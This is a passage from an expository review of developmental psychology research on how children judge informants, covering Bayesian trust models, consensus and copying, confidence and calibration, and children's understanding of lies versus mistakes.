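This would also explain why Pasquini and colleagues' three-year-olds chose roughly at random once both women had made a mistake. A child who assumes everyone means well would conclude that anyone who gets a familiar name wrong is guessing, and would have no reason to prefer a woman who was wrong once over one who was wrong four times. A four-year-old who considers that people might deceive her does have a reason to prefer the woman with one error, because a person who is always wrong may be doing it on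 purpose.

A strong presumption of goodwill also fits the earlier finding that three-year-olds didn't reliably prefer an accurate speaker to a neutral one. In the worked example, a child with the 0.9 prior gives a stranger a 64% chance of naming something correctly, compared with 46% for a child with the 0.6 prior, so the first child has less to learn from hearing the stranger get things right.

However, when Shafto and colleagues fitted the three-year-olds' choices, they kept the prior for knowledge at its value for four-year-olds and varied only the prior for helpfulness. Their fit shows that a change in expected helpfulness is enough to produce the age difference, but a change in expected knowledge might have done so too. They also acknowledge that the three-year-olds may simply not have understood the word "liar".

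Eaves and Shafto later let beliefs about both helpfulness and knowledge vary. They took 11 studies with 24 groups or conditions, covering ages from eight months to about twenty years. For each condition, they tried 4,000 random combinations of prior beliefs and kept the five that best reproduced the results. They then used a statistical method that detects dependence between variables to see which beliefs were related to age. Beliefs about helpfulness changed with age, but beliefs about knowledge hardly did. The model explained the behaviour of 18-month-olds by a firm belief that everyone is helpful, which became weaker and more flexible up to the age of five and a half.

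In this model, learning whether people are helpful is more useful than learning whether they are knowledgeable. Suppose there are *n* possible names. If all you know about two people is that one is helpful and the other isn't, the helpful one will be right *n* + 1 times as often. If all you know is that one is knowledgeable and the other isn't, the knowledgeable one will be right only *n*/2 times as often. With four names, the ratios are five and two. A child who begins to doubt people's goodwill should therefore get considerably better at choosing informants, even if she is no better at judging what they know.

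The analysis has several weaknesses. Only two of the 24 conditions involved children under three, so there is little evidence for the trend at the youngest ages. Eaves and Shafto fitted each condition separately with four adjustable numbers, though some conditions supplied only one or two results to fit. They also admit that the trend arises partly because they included experiments designed to show that children get better at handling deception. The model also failed to reproduce one of the most striking results, that five-year-olds stopped relying on their own teacher after she had named everything wrongly.

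A better test of the idea is whether children who have met more unhelpful people choose informants better than others of the same age, as Eaves and Shafto predict. Children who have older siblings or go to nursery should choose better than children who spend their days with a parent. If they didn't, it would be hard to argue that meeting unhelpful people drives the change.

### Near misses and absurd mistakes

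So far all errors have counted equally, but the kind of mistake can suggest why the person made it. Someone who calls a lion a tiger probably knows something about animals, whereas someone who calls a lion a clock is probably not trying.

Eaves and Shafto added this to the model with a network of 4,870 words, linked when people associate them with each other. An ignorant informant is more likely to guess a word close to the right one, and the probability halves with each link. If the right word were "lion", and "tiger" were one link away and "clock" four, she would say "tiger" eight times as often as "clock". An informant who wants to mislead will prefer a distant word, so the larger the error, the more it suggests deceit rather than ignorance.

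Shiri Einav and Elizabeth Robinson tested children with such errors in 2010. One informant called a tiger a lion and a horse a cow, while the other called the tiger a mouse and the horse a fish, or gave the animals the names of objects. Six- and seven-year-olds preferred the informant with the smaller errors, but four- and five-year-olds had no preference. The model can reproduce both results, but only with different priors for each age group. The younger children may just as well have counted both answers as wrong without considering how large each error was.

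### Shortcuts

Other psychologists doubt that young children usually reason about informants in this way. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), in *The Development of Selective Trust*, propose that children have two ways of deciding. One is fast and automatic, and applies simple rules such as "trust people" and, when there are two of them, "trust the better one". In the other, which is slow and takes effort, children work out what each person is good at and choose the one whose ability suits the task. They use the quick rules by default and sometimes override them with the slower reasoning.

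They support this with an experiment in which the same children faced two kinds of choice. In the first, the two people differed in a single ability, either strength or accuracy. The children picked the more able person for everything, so they expected the stronger one to know the names of new objects. In the second, one person was strong and the other knowledgeable, so neither was better overall. The children then chose the strong person for lifting and the knowledgeable one for names, but only if they could also say who was smart and who was strong. Older children and those with better self-control and working memory made these choices more often.

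This is a problem for any theory in which children simply move from crude rules to better reasoning as they grow up, since the same children used both on the same day. It is also a problem for the Bayesian model, which doesn't explain why physical strength would be evidence of vocabulary. The model could be repaired by assuming that children expect good qualities to go together. A child with that expectation would trust a strong person over a weak one about names, but would stop relying on it once she had specific evidence about both people. However, this doesn't explain why self-control matters for one choice and not the other. We would expect that difference if the second choice required more effort.

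Hermes and colleagues expect adults who are short of time or busy with something else to fall back on trusting the better person for everything, to answer faster, and to be less able to explain their answers. The Bayesian model describes what a good reasoner would conclude, and Shafto and colleagues make no claim about how the brain reaches that conclusion, so the model predicts little about the effects of time pressure. To that extent the two theories are compatible, since the model can describe the slower reasoning and the quick rules can describe what children do when they don't bother with it.

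Some children who appear to trust an informant may not believe what the informant says. Eaves and Shafto included an experiment in which three adults recommended an obviously unsuitable tool, a soft, fluffy one, for crushing a cookie. Asian-American children often agreed with the adults, while Caucasian-American children tended not to. The model could not reproduce the Asian-American children's answers, and Eaves and Shafto consider this a point in its favour because they think those children were avoiding open disagreement. They cite another experiment in which children agreed with a group that the shorter of two lines was longer, then used the longer one when they had to build a bridge. That is good evidence that children can agree with a claim they don't believe. But if every answer the model fails to reproduce can be put down to politeness, the model is difficult to prove wrong. *Varieties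 of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* (2018) similarly separates trust based on evidence of knowledge and intent from trust that people give for interpersonal reasons.

### Attention

Cecilia Heyes has suggested an even simpler explanation, in which children don't judge informants at all. One woman calls a ball a shoe, which clashes with what the child sees, while another names it correctly. The child gets used to attending to the second woman and so learns more from her.

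*Retrospective inferences in selective trust* (Schütte, Mani and Behne, 2020) tested this by reversing the usual order. Forty-two five-year-olds first heard two women disagree about which of two new objects was a "Mido". The women then named familiar objects, one woman correctly and the other incorrectly. The experimenter, who had left the room during this part, came back and asked the children which object was the Mido.

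Of the 42 children, 29 (69%) chose the object that the accurate woman had pointed to, and 31 (74%) did so when they saw the objects again without the women. They couldn't have given the accurate woman's claim more attention when they heard it, because they didn't yet know that she was accurate. They also didn't look at her more while the women named the familiar objects. Children who later chose her object had looked at each woman for an average of 28 seconds.

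When the experimenter asked the children to explain their choices, 17 mentioned how well the women had named things, and 16 of those had chosen the accurate woman's object. Of the 25 who gave no such reason, only 13 had chosen it. This suggests that the children who succeeded did so mostly by reasoning explicitly about the women, and that "trust the better one" was not enough by itself. The comparison is weak, though, because up to five of the 12 who failed may have picked both objects or neither. Children who follow the task more closely may also be better at both choosing and explaining.

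In *The cognitive underpinnings and early development of children's selective trust*, Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues (2024) used eye tracking to look for the attention effect directly. Five-year-olds spent no more time watching the accurate woman than the inaccurate one, whether the women were naming familiar objects or teaching a new word. How long a child watched each woman also didn't predict whose word the child accepted.

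The two women in this experiment each used the word "toma" for a different object. When the experimenter later asked 36 five-year-olds for the toma, 26 handed over the accurate woman's object. He also asked for a "blicket", a word they had never heard, and 25 gave him the other object. This only makes sense if they had accepted the accurate woman's claim and concluded that the other object was the one without a name.

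Together, these results make the attention explanation very unlikely for five-year-olds, but they don't show what kind of judgement the children are making instead. A child could pass all of these tests by deciding that one woman is good at naming things, without any opinion about whether the other was ignorant or deceitful.

### Two-year-olds

Schmid and colleagues gave the same test to 32 children of about 24 months. When asked for the toma, 12 chose the accurate woman's object, 17 chose the inaccurate woman's, and 3 chose both or neither. The children also looked no more at one object than at the other when they heard "toma".

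The task may have been too hard, so in a second study, with 36 toddlers, each woman said the new word twelve times instead of six, and the children got a longer reminder of which woman was accurate. They still showed no preference. In a third study, with 35 toddlers, the women no longer contradicted each other. One taught "toma" for one object and the other taught "shoofie" for the other object. The toddlers now looked at the right object when they heard its name, and did so equally well for both women's words.

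So two-year-olds could learn the words but did not use the women's accuracy to decide which woman to trust. In two earlier studies, two-year-olds, unlike three-year-olds, also failed to favour the more reliable of two people who said where something was hidden. However, the only evidence that the toddlers had learned the words is where they looked. When they had to pick up the objects, they did no better than chance, so they may not have learned the words very well.

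Several older experiments had seemed to show selective trust in children this young. In most of them, each child met only one speaker, either accurate or inaccurate, and children of 18 to 24 months learned new words somewhat better from an accurate one. Schmid and colleagues think the children were confused by an adult who kept calling things by the wrong names. They point out that 18-month-olds with an inaccurate speaker also did worse when she asked for a ball or some other object whose name they already knew, which general confusion would cause but distrust of her new words would not.

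A study by Luchkina and colleagues (2018) doesn't fit so easily. They introduced 18-month-olds to both an accurate and an inaccurate speaker, so every child had the same strange experience. One of the speakers then taught a new word. The infants learned it only if the accurate speaker was the teacher. Schmid and colleagues leave open whether this result reflects a real ability or the particular method.

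If they are right about the one-speaker experiments, the early part of Eaves and Shafto's trend has less support. For 18-month-olds, the trend relies on the finding that infants looked longer at a speaker who misnamed objects. Looking longer shows that the infants noticed something odd, but not that they had any view of her goodwill, strong or weak, or would have believed her less about something new.

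### Knowing how someone came to be right

A record of right and wrong answers can mislead a child who ignores how the informant got them. Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust*, showed four- and five-year-olds two puppets with identical records. The experimenter explained that one of the puppets had secretly peeked under three cups, each hiding a toy animal. When asked about a cup, one puppet named the animal before lifting the cup, and the other named it afterwards. Each puppet did this for two cups and was right both times.

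Of 64 children, 69% said that the puppet who answered before looking was the one who had peeked, and 75% said that this puppet would know what was under the last cup. In another experiment, nobody had asked the children to think about which puppet knew more. When the puppets disagreed about the last cup, 24 of 32 children believed the one who had answered before looking.

A child who only counted right answers would have had no preference. The model as Shafto and colleagues published it would also predict none, because it uses only whether an informant's label matches the truth. But the principle behind the model applies well to this case. A puppet that has just lifted the cup will be right whether or not it peeked earlier, so its answer is no evidence of peeking, whereas a puppet that hasn't lifted the cup will probably be right only if it peeked. If it would otherwise have had to guess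 among ten animals, two correct answers favour peeking by a hundred to one. Almost a third of the children picked the wrong puppet, so by that standard they were rather unsure.

*The Quantity-Competence Presumption* (2026) describes another case in which counting right answers gives the wrong result. One character said only things that had to be true, which told the children nothing, while the other made informative statements that they couldn't check. Children preferred to learn from the informative character, on some measures at age four and on all of them at age five. The model's likelihood suggests that this preference is sensible, because a helpful person who knows something will choose words that change what the listener believes, and statements that have to be true don't do that.

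Aboody and colleagues also tested whether children track exactly what someone knows. After the puppets had left, the experimenter and the child swapped the last animal for a different one. Neither puppet could know about the swap, but 62.5% of the children still said that the one who had peeked would know what was there. They took about two seconds longer to answer this than to say who had peeked, so they may have had doubts and chosen the puppet that had at least known once. When other children could tell one puppet about the new animal, they showed no clear preference, which is what we would expect if they thought both were ignorant. But some may have wanted to correct the peeker and others to punish it, and the results can't distinguish these explanations.

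These experiments are about why someone was right. There is less evidence that preschoolers can work out why someone was wrong. Aboody and colleagues cite work by Erika Nurmsoo and Elizabeth Robinson, who found that preschoolers did not distinguish between a speaker who misnamed an object while blindfolded and one who misnamed it in plain view. The children held the blindfolded speaker's mistake against her even though it gave no evidence of whether she knew the word. Children don't ignore such circumstances altogether, since other studies found that they will trust someone who has been wrong before if she now has the information she needs.

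## Rating informants when no answer is known

A child can trust a speaker less for calling a ball a shoe, but she can't check most of what people tell her. She can still notice whether her informants agree with one another and how sure they sound.

### Majorities and dissenters

Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris (2009), in *Going With the Flow*, tested whether three- and four-year-olds use agreement among informants. In their first experiment, 32 children watched films of four women sitting behind three unfamiliar objects. A voice asked the women to show it the "modi". Three pointed to one object and the fourth to another, and the child then said which object he or she thought was the modi. This happened four times with new objects, and the same woman dissented every time. Two women from the majority then left. The remaining majority member and the dissenter gave conflicting names for four more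 objects, and the children answered the usual questions about whom to ask, whose name to accept and who was better at naming things.

Three hands pointing at an object may draw a child's attention to it regardless of what she thinks of the people pointing. In a second experiment, with 33 children, only two women agreed and the dissenter pointed with both hands, so that each of the two objects had two hands pointing at it.

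| Share of choices | Age 3 | Age 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the majority (three against one) | 67% | 70% |
| Sided with the majority (two against one) | 63% | 80% |
| Later preferred the majority's member (three against one) | 61% | 64% |
| Later preferred the majority's member (two against one) | 62% | 65% |

Children of both ages sided with the majority far more often than chance. With three objects, a child pointing at random would have done so a third of the time. This is a fair comparison even though nobody had pointed to the third object, because about a quarter of the children chose it anyway.

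The later preference is weaker but more interesting, because the rest of the majority had gone by then. The children had never seen either woman be right or wrong about anything, and they trusted one more only because other people had agreed with her.

The children may have liked her more. Corriveau and colleagues suggest checking whether children also favour people who agree with others when it comes to sharing or helping, which would point to liking rather than a judgement of knowledge. Some conformity is social. Daniel Haun and Michael Tomasello found in 2011 that young children went along with a group less often when they could answer in private. The children may also have favoured her because the questions were about the names of objects. A word means whatever most speakers use it to mean, so a majority can hardly be wrong about an object's name, though it can easily be wrong about what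 is in a box.

### What agreement reveals

Agreement is evidence of accuracy because people who know the answer all give the same one, while people who are guessing often differ. If three women guessed independently among three objects, they would all pick the same one a ninth of the time, and four times in a row about once in 6,600 attempts. So when three women agree four times, either they know the words or something else is making them give the same answers.

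With enough questions, a learner can go further and work out how accurate each informant is. The statisticians Dawid and Skene gave a general method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), using the example of several doctors who had assessed the same patients. The method starts from provisional answers, such as the majority's, and uses them to estimate how often each informant makes each kind of error. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the better informants, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. (Engineers use the same idea to combine conflicting labels in training data.)

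For yes/no questions and three informants, ordinary algebra is enough. Suppose that each informant is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no, and that their errors are independent, so one informant's mistake on a question doesn't make another's more likely. Let *p* be an informant's accuracy and let *x* = 2*p* − 1. Then *x* is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Two informants agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

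P(agree) = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) = (1 + *x*₁*x*₂)/2

If three informants have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, their values of *x* are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The first and second agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%.

A learner who has no answer key sees only those three percentages. Doubling each one and subtracting 1 gives her the products *x*₁*x*₂ = 0.48, *x*₁*x*₃ = 0.16 and *x*₂*x*₃ = 0.12. She can then isolate the first informant:

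*x*₁² = (*x*₁*x*₂)(*x*₁*x*₃)/(*x*₂*x*₃) = 0.48 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64

This makes *x*₁ equal to 0.8 and the first informant's accuracy 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.16 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.2 for the others, so their accuracies are 0.8 and 0.6, and she has found all three without knowing any of the answers.

However, the square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, in which case the accuracies would be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The three informants would agree with each other equally often whether they were mostly right or mostly wrong. A little trusted evidence can distinguish the two cases. If the learner knows the answer to one question and all three informants get it right, that multiplies the odds that they are mostly right rather than mostly wrong by 54. A child who already assumes that most people are knowledgeable and mean well needs hardly any such evidence.

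Once the learner has worked out how accurate each informant is, she can do better than always following the majority. In this example, the majority is right 87.6% of the time, while the first informant alone is right 90% of the time. So when the other two outvote the first, the learner does better to believe the first.

But the method needs a lot of questions. With only 100, each observed rate of agreement will typically be off by about five percentage points. If the second and third informants agreed on 61 questions instead of 56, the first informant's estimated accuracy would be 0.80 instead of 0.90. If they agreed on 51, the estimate would be above 1, which is impossible. A preschooler who has watched four short films can't use this method, although she can still notice which informant disagrees with the others.

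### When one informant copies another

The calculation also requires the informants' errors to be independent. Suppose the third informant copies the first. These two now always agree, and each agrees with the second informant on 74% of questions. The products become 1, 0.48 and 0.48, so *x*₁² = 0.48 × 1/0.48 = 1. The calculation now rates the first informant and the copier as always right, although both are wrong a tenth of the time. The second informant's estimated accuracy drops from 0.8 to 0.74, because the calculation counts every disagreement as her error.

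The three rates of agreement can't reveal the mistake, since two infallible informants would produce the same rates. A fourth informant makes it possible to check. The check uses *c*₁₂, which is twice the rate of agreement between informants 1 and 2, minus 1, and the same quantity for the other pairs. If all errors are independent, *c*₁₂ × *c*₃₄ must equal *c*₁₃ × *c*₂₄, since both are the product of all four values of *x*. If the fourth informant is independent and has an accuracy of 0.6, *c*₁₂ × *c*₃₄ is 0.077 but *c*₁₃ × *c*₂₄ is 0.12, so some of the informants must be connected. This check also takes many questions, so it is usually easier to find out who saw something and who only heard about it.

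### Do children notice a shared source?

In *Learning from multiple informants*, Kim and Spelke (2020) showed four-year-olds a cartoon about talking circles. One circle had two friends and another had none. Both looked into a box, and the one with friends then whispered to its friends. All three said that the box held a brush, for example, while the lone circle said that it held a key. The 16 children in this condition tended to believe the group, although each claim came from a single observer.

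Repetition alone didn't have this effect. Another 16 children heard the circle with friends make her claim three times while the friends said nothing. These children showed no preference for either circle.

In a second experiment, the circle with friends never looked inside. While her friends were away, she announced that she was going to pretend to know what was there and tell them. This time the children sided with the lone circle, who had looked.

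Kim and Spelke conclude that four-year-olds care about the basis for a consensus. That seems right, but the children only had to reject a group in which nobody had looked. They didn't have to see that three reports from one observer are weaker evidence than three reports from three observers. It is also unclear whether the children made a mistake in the first experiment. The friends added no observation of their own, but they knew the observer and accepted what she said, which could suggest that she is usually reliable. Adults, too, find one person's report more trustworthy when others endorse it.

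Other experiments that Kim and Spelke review show how strongly a majority can sway young children. In one, children under five sided with a group against a lone dissenter who had better access to the facts. In another, only those aged about six preferred a dissenter with a good record to a majority with a bad one.

*Reframing Children's Judgments of Consensus Reliability as a Process of Information Aggregation* (Levush, 2023), a dissertation on how children judge groups that agree, describes two more direct tests of whether children notice copying. Hu and colleagues (2015) showed four-year-olds two groups of four people who disagreed about which of two boxes held the better toy or snack. Everyone in one group had looked, while in the other group one person had looked and the rest had relied on what someone told them. The children followed the group in which everyone had looked. But when the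 group relying on hearsay was larger, the children no longer had a preference. They apparently valued first-hand observation but also gave some weight to the number of people who agreed.

In 2018, Shiri Einav tested children aged five to nine with questions about a made-up country called Markovia. The informants had all attended the same lesson about it and answered by holding up picture cards. In one group they looked straight ahead, while in the other, two of them leaned over to look at the first informant's card before answering. Eight- and nine-year-olds, like adults, preferred the group that hadn't copied, and they explained why. Five- and six-year-olds chose at random, although they had seen the copying. Among the six-year-olds who gave a reason, about half preferred the independent group because its members had answered for themselves. The rest preferred the copiers because they had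 looked at someone's answer, which may seem to a young child like a sensible way to get things right.

Levush cites *Says who?* (2022), by Aboody and colleagues, as further evidence that children don't reliably discount reports from a shared source until middle childhood.

People seldom say where they got their beliefs, so a learner often has to guess from their backgrounds whether they had the same source. Levush tested this with 144 children aged seven to nine and 48 adults. Participants heard about a planet with several kinds of alien and had to find out why natural events happened there. On each question, a group with several kinds of alien and a group with only one kind gave different explanations, and participants chose which group was better to ask. For some questions, participants also learned whether the members of each group went to the same school. The table shows the estimated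 share who favoured the mixed group.

| Age | Schools not mentioned | Mixed group from different schools, uniform group from one | Mixed group from one school, uniform group from different ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 59% | 55% | 49% |
| 8 | 62% | 65% | 42% |
| 9 | 83% | 86% | 23% |
| Adults | 99% | >99% | 8% |

Seven-year-olds were close to guessing throughout. Nine-year-olds preferred the mixed group unless its members had all gone to one school, in which case they chose aliens of a single kind who had gone to different schools. So they cared about where the aliens had learned things, not just about variety, and used the kinds of alien as a clue when they had nothing better. One child explained that if aliens who had been taught differently "agree on something that probably means it's generally correct".

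Children succeed at different ages in these studies mainly because the tasks differ. Four-year-olds can dismiss a consensus when they learn that nobody in it looked. Children don't recognise until about eight that a consensus with one real source counts for little more than that source alone, and they may need another year to work this out from people's backgrounds.

### Confidence

A speaker's apparent confidence is easier to use, because the child needs to hear only one informant make one claim. Even two-year-olds are more likely to copy someone who looks confident than someone who shrugs and hesitates.

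In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014) tested 96 four- and five-year-olds to see whether confidence outweighs a bad track record. Half of them heard two women give conflicting facts about unfamiliar animals, such as a lanternfish. One woman raised a finger and said things like "Oh, I know!", and the other shrugged and said "I guess". The children believed the confident woman on 58.8% of trials, slightly but significantly more than half.

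The other children first heard the same women talk about familiar animals. The confident woman was always wrong, saying for example that whales live in the ground, and the hesitant one was always right. These children believed the confident woman about the new animals on 40.5% of trials. Most of the change came from the older half of the group, who believed her on 32% of trials. The younger half, up to just past their fifth birthday, believed her on 49%.

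Forgetting doesn't explain the age difference. Most children could say at the end which woman had been right, and the link between age and trusting her was at least as strong among those children. The younger children may not have known which cue was better, or they may have known but found a confident manner hard to ignore.

But confidence had only a small effect in this experiment. Each woman gave one of two sets of answers about the new animals, and which set she gave affected the children's choices at least as much as whether they had seen the women be right or wrong.

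A child can also follow a confident person without thinking that person knowledgeable. Fobert (2024) tested this in *An Investigation of the Epistemic and Social Credibility Cues Guiding Children's Selective Social Learning* by showing 84 children aged three to eight a confident woman and a hesitant one naming pictures that the children couldn't see. The children then looked at cards with right and wrong labels and guessed which woman had written each. Six- to eight-year-olds said the confident woman had written 66% of the right labels but only 40% of the wrong ones. Three- to five-year-olds said she had written 58% of the right labels and 52% of the wrong ones, neither reliably different from guessing.

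Fobert let another 87 children see the pictures, so they knew that the confident woman was usually wrong and the hesitant one always right. The older children attributed only 23% of the right labels to the confident woman, and 86% of the wrong ones. Older children treated her confidence as a sign of knowledge only when they had no better evidence. The younger children also attributed most of the wrong labels to her (61%), but they didn't reliably credit the hesitant woman with the right ones.

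Older children are not always so careful when they have no record to consult. In an earlier study by Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues, five- and six-year-olds deferred to people who were confident about things nobody could know, such as the number of leaves on all the trees in the world.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how sure an informant sounds and how often the informant is right. Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten questions and get seven right. Anna says "I know" five times and is right every time, and says "I'm guessing" the other five times and is right twice. Ben says "I know" all ten times. If they now disagree and both say "I know", the learner should believe Anna despite their equal scores, because she has always been right when she said "I know" and Ben has been right only 70% of the time.

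A learner has to know some of the answers to judge an informant's calibration. But once she has judged it, she can use it to decide how seriously to take the informant's confidence on questions whose answers she doesn't know.

Tenney and colleagues (2011) told adults and five- and six-year-olds a story about an accident in which two witnesses each got one fact right and one wrong. One witness was confident both times, while the other was confident only about the fact she got right. Both then gave further testimony with confidence. Adults believed the witness whose confidence had matched her accuracy, but the children believed the one who had always been confident. Adults who had to do something else at the same time answered like the children, so judging witnesses by their calibration seems to take effort.

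The most detailed study is *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration* (Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026). Its Bayesian model is similar to the one for knowledge and helpfulness, but with self-knowledge in place of intentions. In the model, the learner infers how much an informant knows in general and whether the informant can tell what she knows from what she doesn't.

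In a simplified version of the model, everyone knows the answer to half of all questions and guesses between two options on the rest. 80% of people have self-knowledge, meaning they say "I know" only when they do. The other 20% say "I know" or "I'm guessing" at random. An informant who says "I know" and is wrong can't have self-knowledge, so her next "I know" has a 75% chance of being right. If she instead says "I'm guessing" and is wrong, her chance of having self-knowledge rises from 80% to 89%, because people without it admit to guessing only half the time. Her next "I know" then has a 97% chance of being right. In the full model, people sometimes misspeak, so one error is less decisive, and errors also lower the estimate of how much the informant knows in general.

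In the experiments, an informant said which of two blocks would make a machine play music, and said either that she knew or that she was guessing. After she left, an assistant showed that the block she chose never worked and the other always did. The informant then came back with two new blocks and said she knew which one worked.

The odds that adults followed the informant were about a third as high if she had been confident the first time as if she had been guessing. When the evidence against her first claim was ambiguous, there was no clear difference, as one would expect if adults were giving her the benefit of the doubt. Another group of adults saw two informants make the same wrong claim, one confidently and one as a guess. When both later claimed to know but disagreed, the adults favoured the one who had guessed by odds of 2.35 to 1. Overall, a model that tracked both informants' general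 knowledge and their self-knowledge best fitted the adults' responses.

When three-year-olds saw that the informant's first claim was wrong, only 19% still chose her block. But 80% followed her on the new blocks, nearly as many as the 85% of other three-year-olds who had followed an informant before seeing any evidence. Whether she had been confident or guessing made no clear difference. The children's choices showed only weak signs that they were tracking her accuracy, and none that they were tracking her calibration.

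To study four-year-olds, Gelpí and colleagues first used data from an experiment by Bridgers and colleagues (2016). The best model tracked the informant's general knowledge but not her self-knowledge. However, it beat the model that tracked both by a factor of only about three, which barely met Gelpí and colleagues' standard for meaningful evidence.

They then gave four-year-olds the task with two informants, hoping that a direct comparison would make calibration easier to notice. The 49 children who saw both informants proved wrong split about 55% to 45% between the two informants' new blocks, which is indistinguishable from chance. Children who tracked only accuracy would choose at random here, because both informants had made the same mistake. But a model in which children tracked neither accuracy nor calibration fitted best, so this experiment doesn't confirm that four-year-olds tracked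 accuracy.

Other studies suggest that four-year-olds are more capable. Kushnir and Koenig (2017) found that they would believe someone who had earlier admitted not knowing, but not someone who had been confidently wrong. The children didn't necessarily understand calibration. A person who only admits ignorance hasn't said anything false, so a child who just counted errors would make the same choice. In the experiments with the machine, both informants made a false claim, so children couldn't choose between them by counting errors.

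Birch and colleagues (2020) found that children as young as four do take calibration into account, which is harder to reconcile with these results. Perhaps four-year-olds can use calibration when a task makes it obvious but don't yet do so routinely. If so, one reason may be that four- and five-year-olds treat confidence as a sign of what someone knows at that moment, not as a lasting trait, as recent work by Juteau and colleagues suggests. A child who thinks this way would see no reason to doubt a person who says "I know" today just because that person said it yesterday and was wrong.

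## Telling a lie from a mistake

Someone who says "I know" and turns out to be wrong may have overestimated what she knew, or she may have known the right answer and given a different one on purpose. Adults call her a liar only if she did it on purpose, but young children often call an honest mistake a lie too.

### The parts of a lie

In a typical lie, the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and she intends the hearer to believe it. *Theory of Mind and Preschoolers' Understanding of Misdeed and Politeness Lies* (Vendetti, Kamawar and Andrews, 2019) defines lying by the speaker's belief and intention alone, so under this definition a liar can say something true by accident.

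Most lies a child meets have all three parts, so she can't learn which parts matter just from hearing adults call them lies. To find out which parts she uses to judge whether something is a lie, psychologists tell her stories that change some parts and keep the others. In each case below, Sam tells Mia that the biscuit tin is empty.

| Case | Is it false? | Does Sam believe it is false? | Does he mean to deceive? |
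|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lie: he has seen the biscuits and wants them for himself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest mistake: he thinks someone has eaten them | Yes | No | No |
| Joke: he is holding the full tin and grinning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lie that comes true: he wants the biscuits, but someone has already eaten them | No | Yes | Yes |

A child who judges only by whether a statement is false will call the mistake and the joke lies, and will say that Sam told the truth when his lie happened to come true. Someone who judges by the speaker's belief and intention will give the opposite answer in all three cases.

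Most experiments compare only ordinary lies with honest mistakes. These differ in both the speaker's belief and the speaker's intention, so a child who tells them apart might be using either.

### Falsity comes first

Jean Piaget took up this question in 1932, and much of the later research compared intended lies with honest mistakes and slips of the tongue. According to a review of these studies by Vendetti and colleagues, children stop calling all three lies at about age eight. *It takes one to know one* (Yeter, Kooi and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1984 study in which Heinz Wimmer, Silvia Gruber and Josef Perner found that four- to six-year-olds called a well-meant false statement a lie rather than a mistake. Airenti and Angeleri (2011) mention other studies in which children counted irony, or a remark about a chicken as big as an elephant, as a lie.

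In some of these studies, however, the same children judged liars and mistaken speakers differently when asked how good or bad each speaker had been. They had noticed a difference between the speakers that did not affect how they used the word "lie".

Strichartz and Burton (1990), in *Lies and Truth*, studied how 150 people in five age groups, from nursery school to adulthood, used the words "lie" and "truth". They concluded that people develop a prototype for each word, a typical example they compare new cases to. If so, a statement that shares only some features with a typical lie can be hard to classify, and a child's prototype may give more weight to falsity than an adult's does.

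The recent preprint *If Someone is Wrong but Sincere, Is It a Lie?* describes a more complete test, with 194 children aged five to six or nine to ten. The researchers used comics in which a character said something true or false, honestly or dishonestly, for a kind or a selfish reason. The younger children relied more on whether the statement was false, and the older ones more on what the character intended. The researchers had told the children whether the character was being honest, so the younger ones had that information but gave it less weight.

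Children seem to start with falsity because they understand it earliest. In *Right and righteous*, Lyon, Quas and Carrick (2013) tested 104 children aged two to five and found that even the youngest accepted true statements and rejected false ones. When story characters named an object correctly or incorrectly, children over two could usually say which had told the truth and which had lied. They learned to use the words "truth" and "lie" at about the same time as they came to see true statements as good and false ones as bad.

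But the stories gave no hint of what the characters knew or wanted. An adult who hears only that someone called an object by the wrong name has no reason to say he lied, so the answer scored as correct was the one a child would give if she thought "lie" meant "false statement".

In *Epistemology for Beginners*, Mascaro and Morin (2015) report six studies with 140 children that also point to an early grasp of falsity. Three-year-olds could treat beliefs and statements as false, and four-year-olds could work out that a double denial ("It is not true that it is not true that...") amounts to an assertion. So a preschooler who calls a mistake a lie probably understands falsity but hasn't yet learned that "lie" means more than a false statement.

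Young children also confuse lying with bad behaviour in general. Wandrey, Quas and Lyon (2012), in *Does valence matter?*, told 51 four- to six-year-olds about characters who admitted or denied doing something good or bad. The children identified liars and truth-tellers more accurately when the act was good. If a character admits to breaking a vase, a child who thinks "lie" covers anything naughty may call the confession a lie. Researchers often use stories about wrongdoing, and therefore underestimate how well children can distinguish lies from the truth.

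The word "lie" also carries an accusation. *Assessing children's competency to take the oath in court* (2016) cites a 1983 study in which most children under 11 denied ever having told a lie, which is hard to believe given how often researchers have recorded children lying at home. It also mentions that young children are sometimes better at saying whether a statement is the truth than whether it is a lie, possibly because they don't like to use such a negative word.

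### "Lying or mistaken?"

In *Breaking the Mold*, Siegal and Peterson (1996) argued that earlier researchers had underestimated preschoolers by asking the wrong question. They showed children aged three to five some mouldy bread and two teddy bears, only one of which could see the mould. The experimenter then hid the mould under Vegemite spread, and both bears told a hungry friend that the bread was okay to eat. When the experimenter asked whether a bear was lying or mistaken, rather than whether it was lying or not, many children of every age answered correctly.

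The wording could matter. A child who knows that the bread is mouldy may be reluctant to say that a bear was "not lying", because that sounds as though the bear was right. "Mistaken" lets her say that the bear was wrong without accusing it of lying.

However, the new question also makes it easier to pass by luck. There are two bears and two words, so a child may assume that one bear lied and the other made a mistake. If she then assigns the words at random, she will get both right half the time. If only half the children in a group understand the difference and the rest guess this way, three quarters of the group would still pass. A child with only a vague idea that lying is worse than being wrong could also pass by giving the worse word to the bear that had seen the mould.

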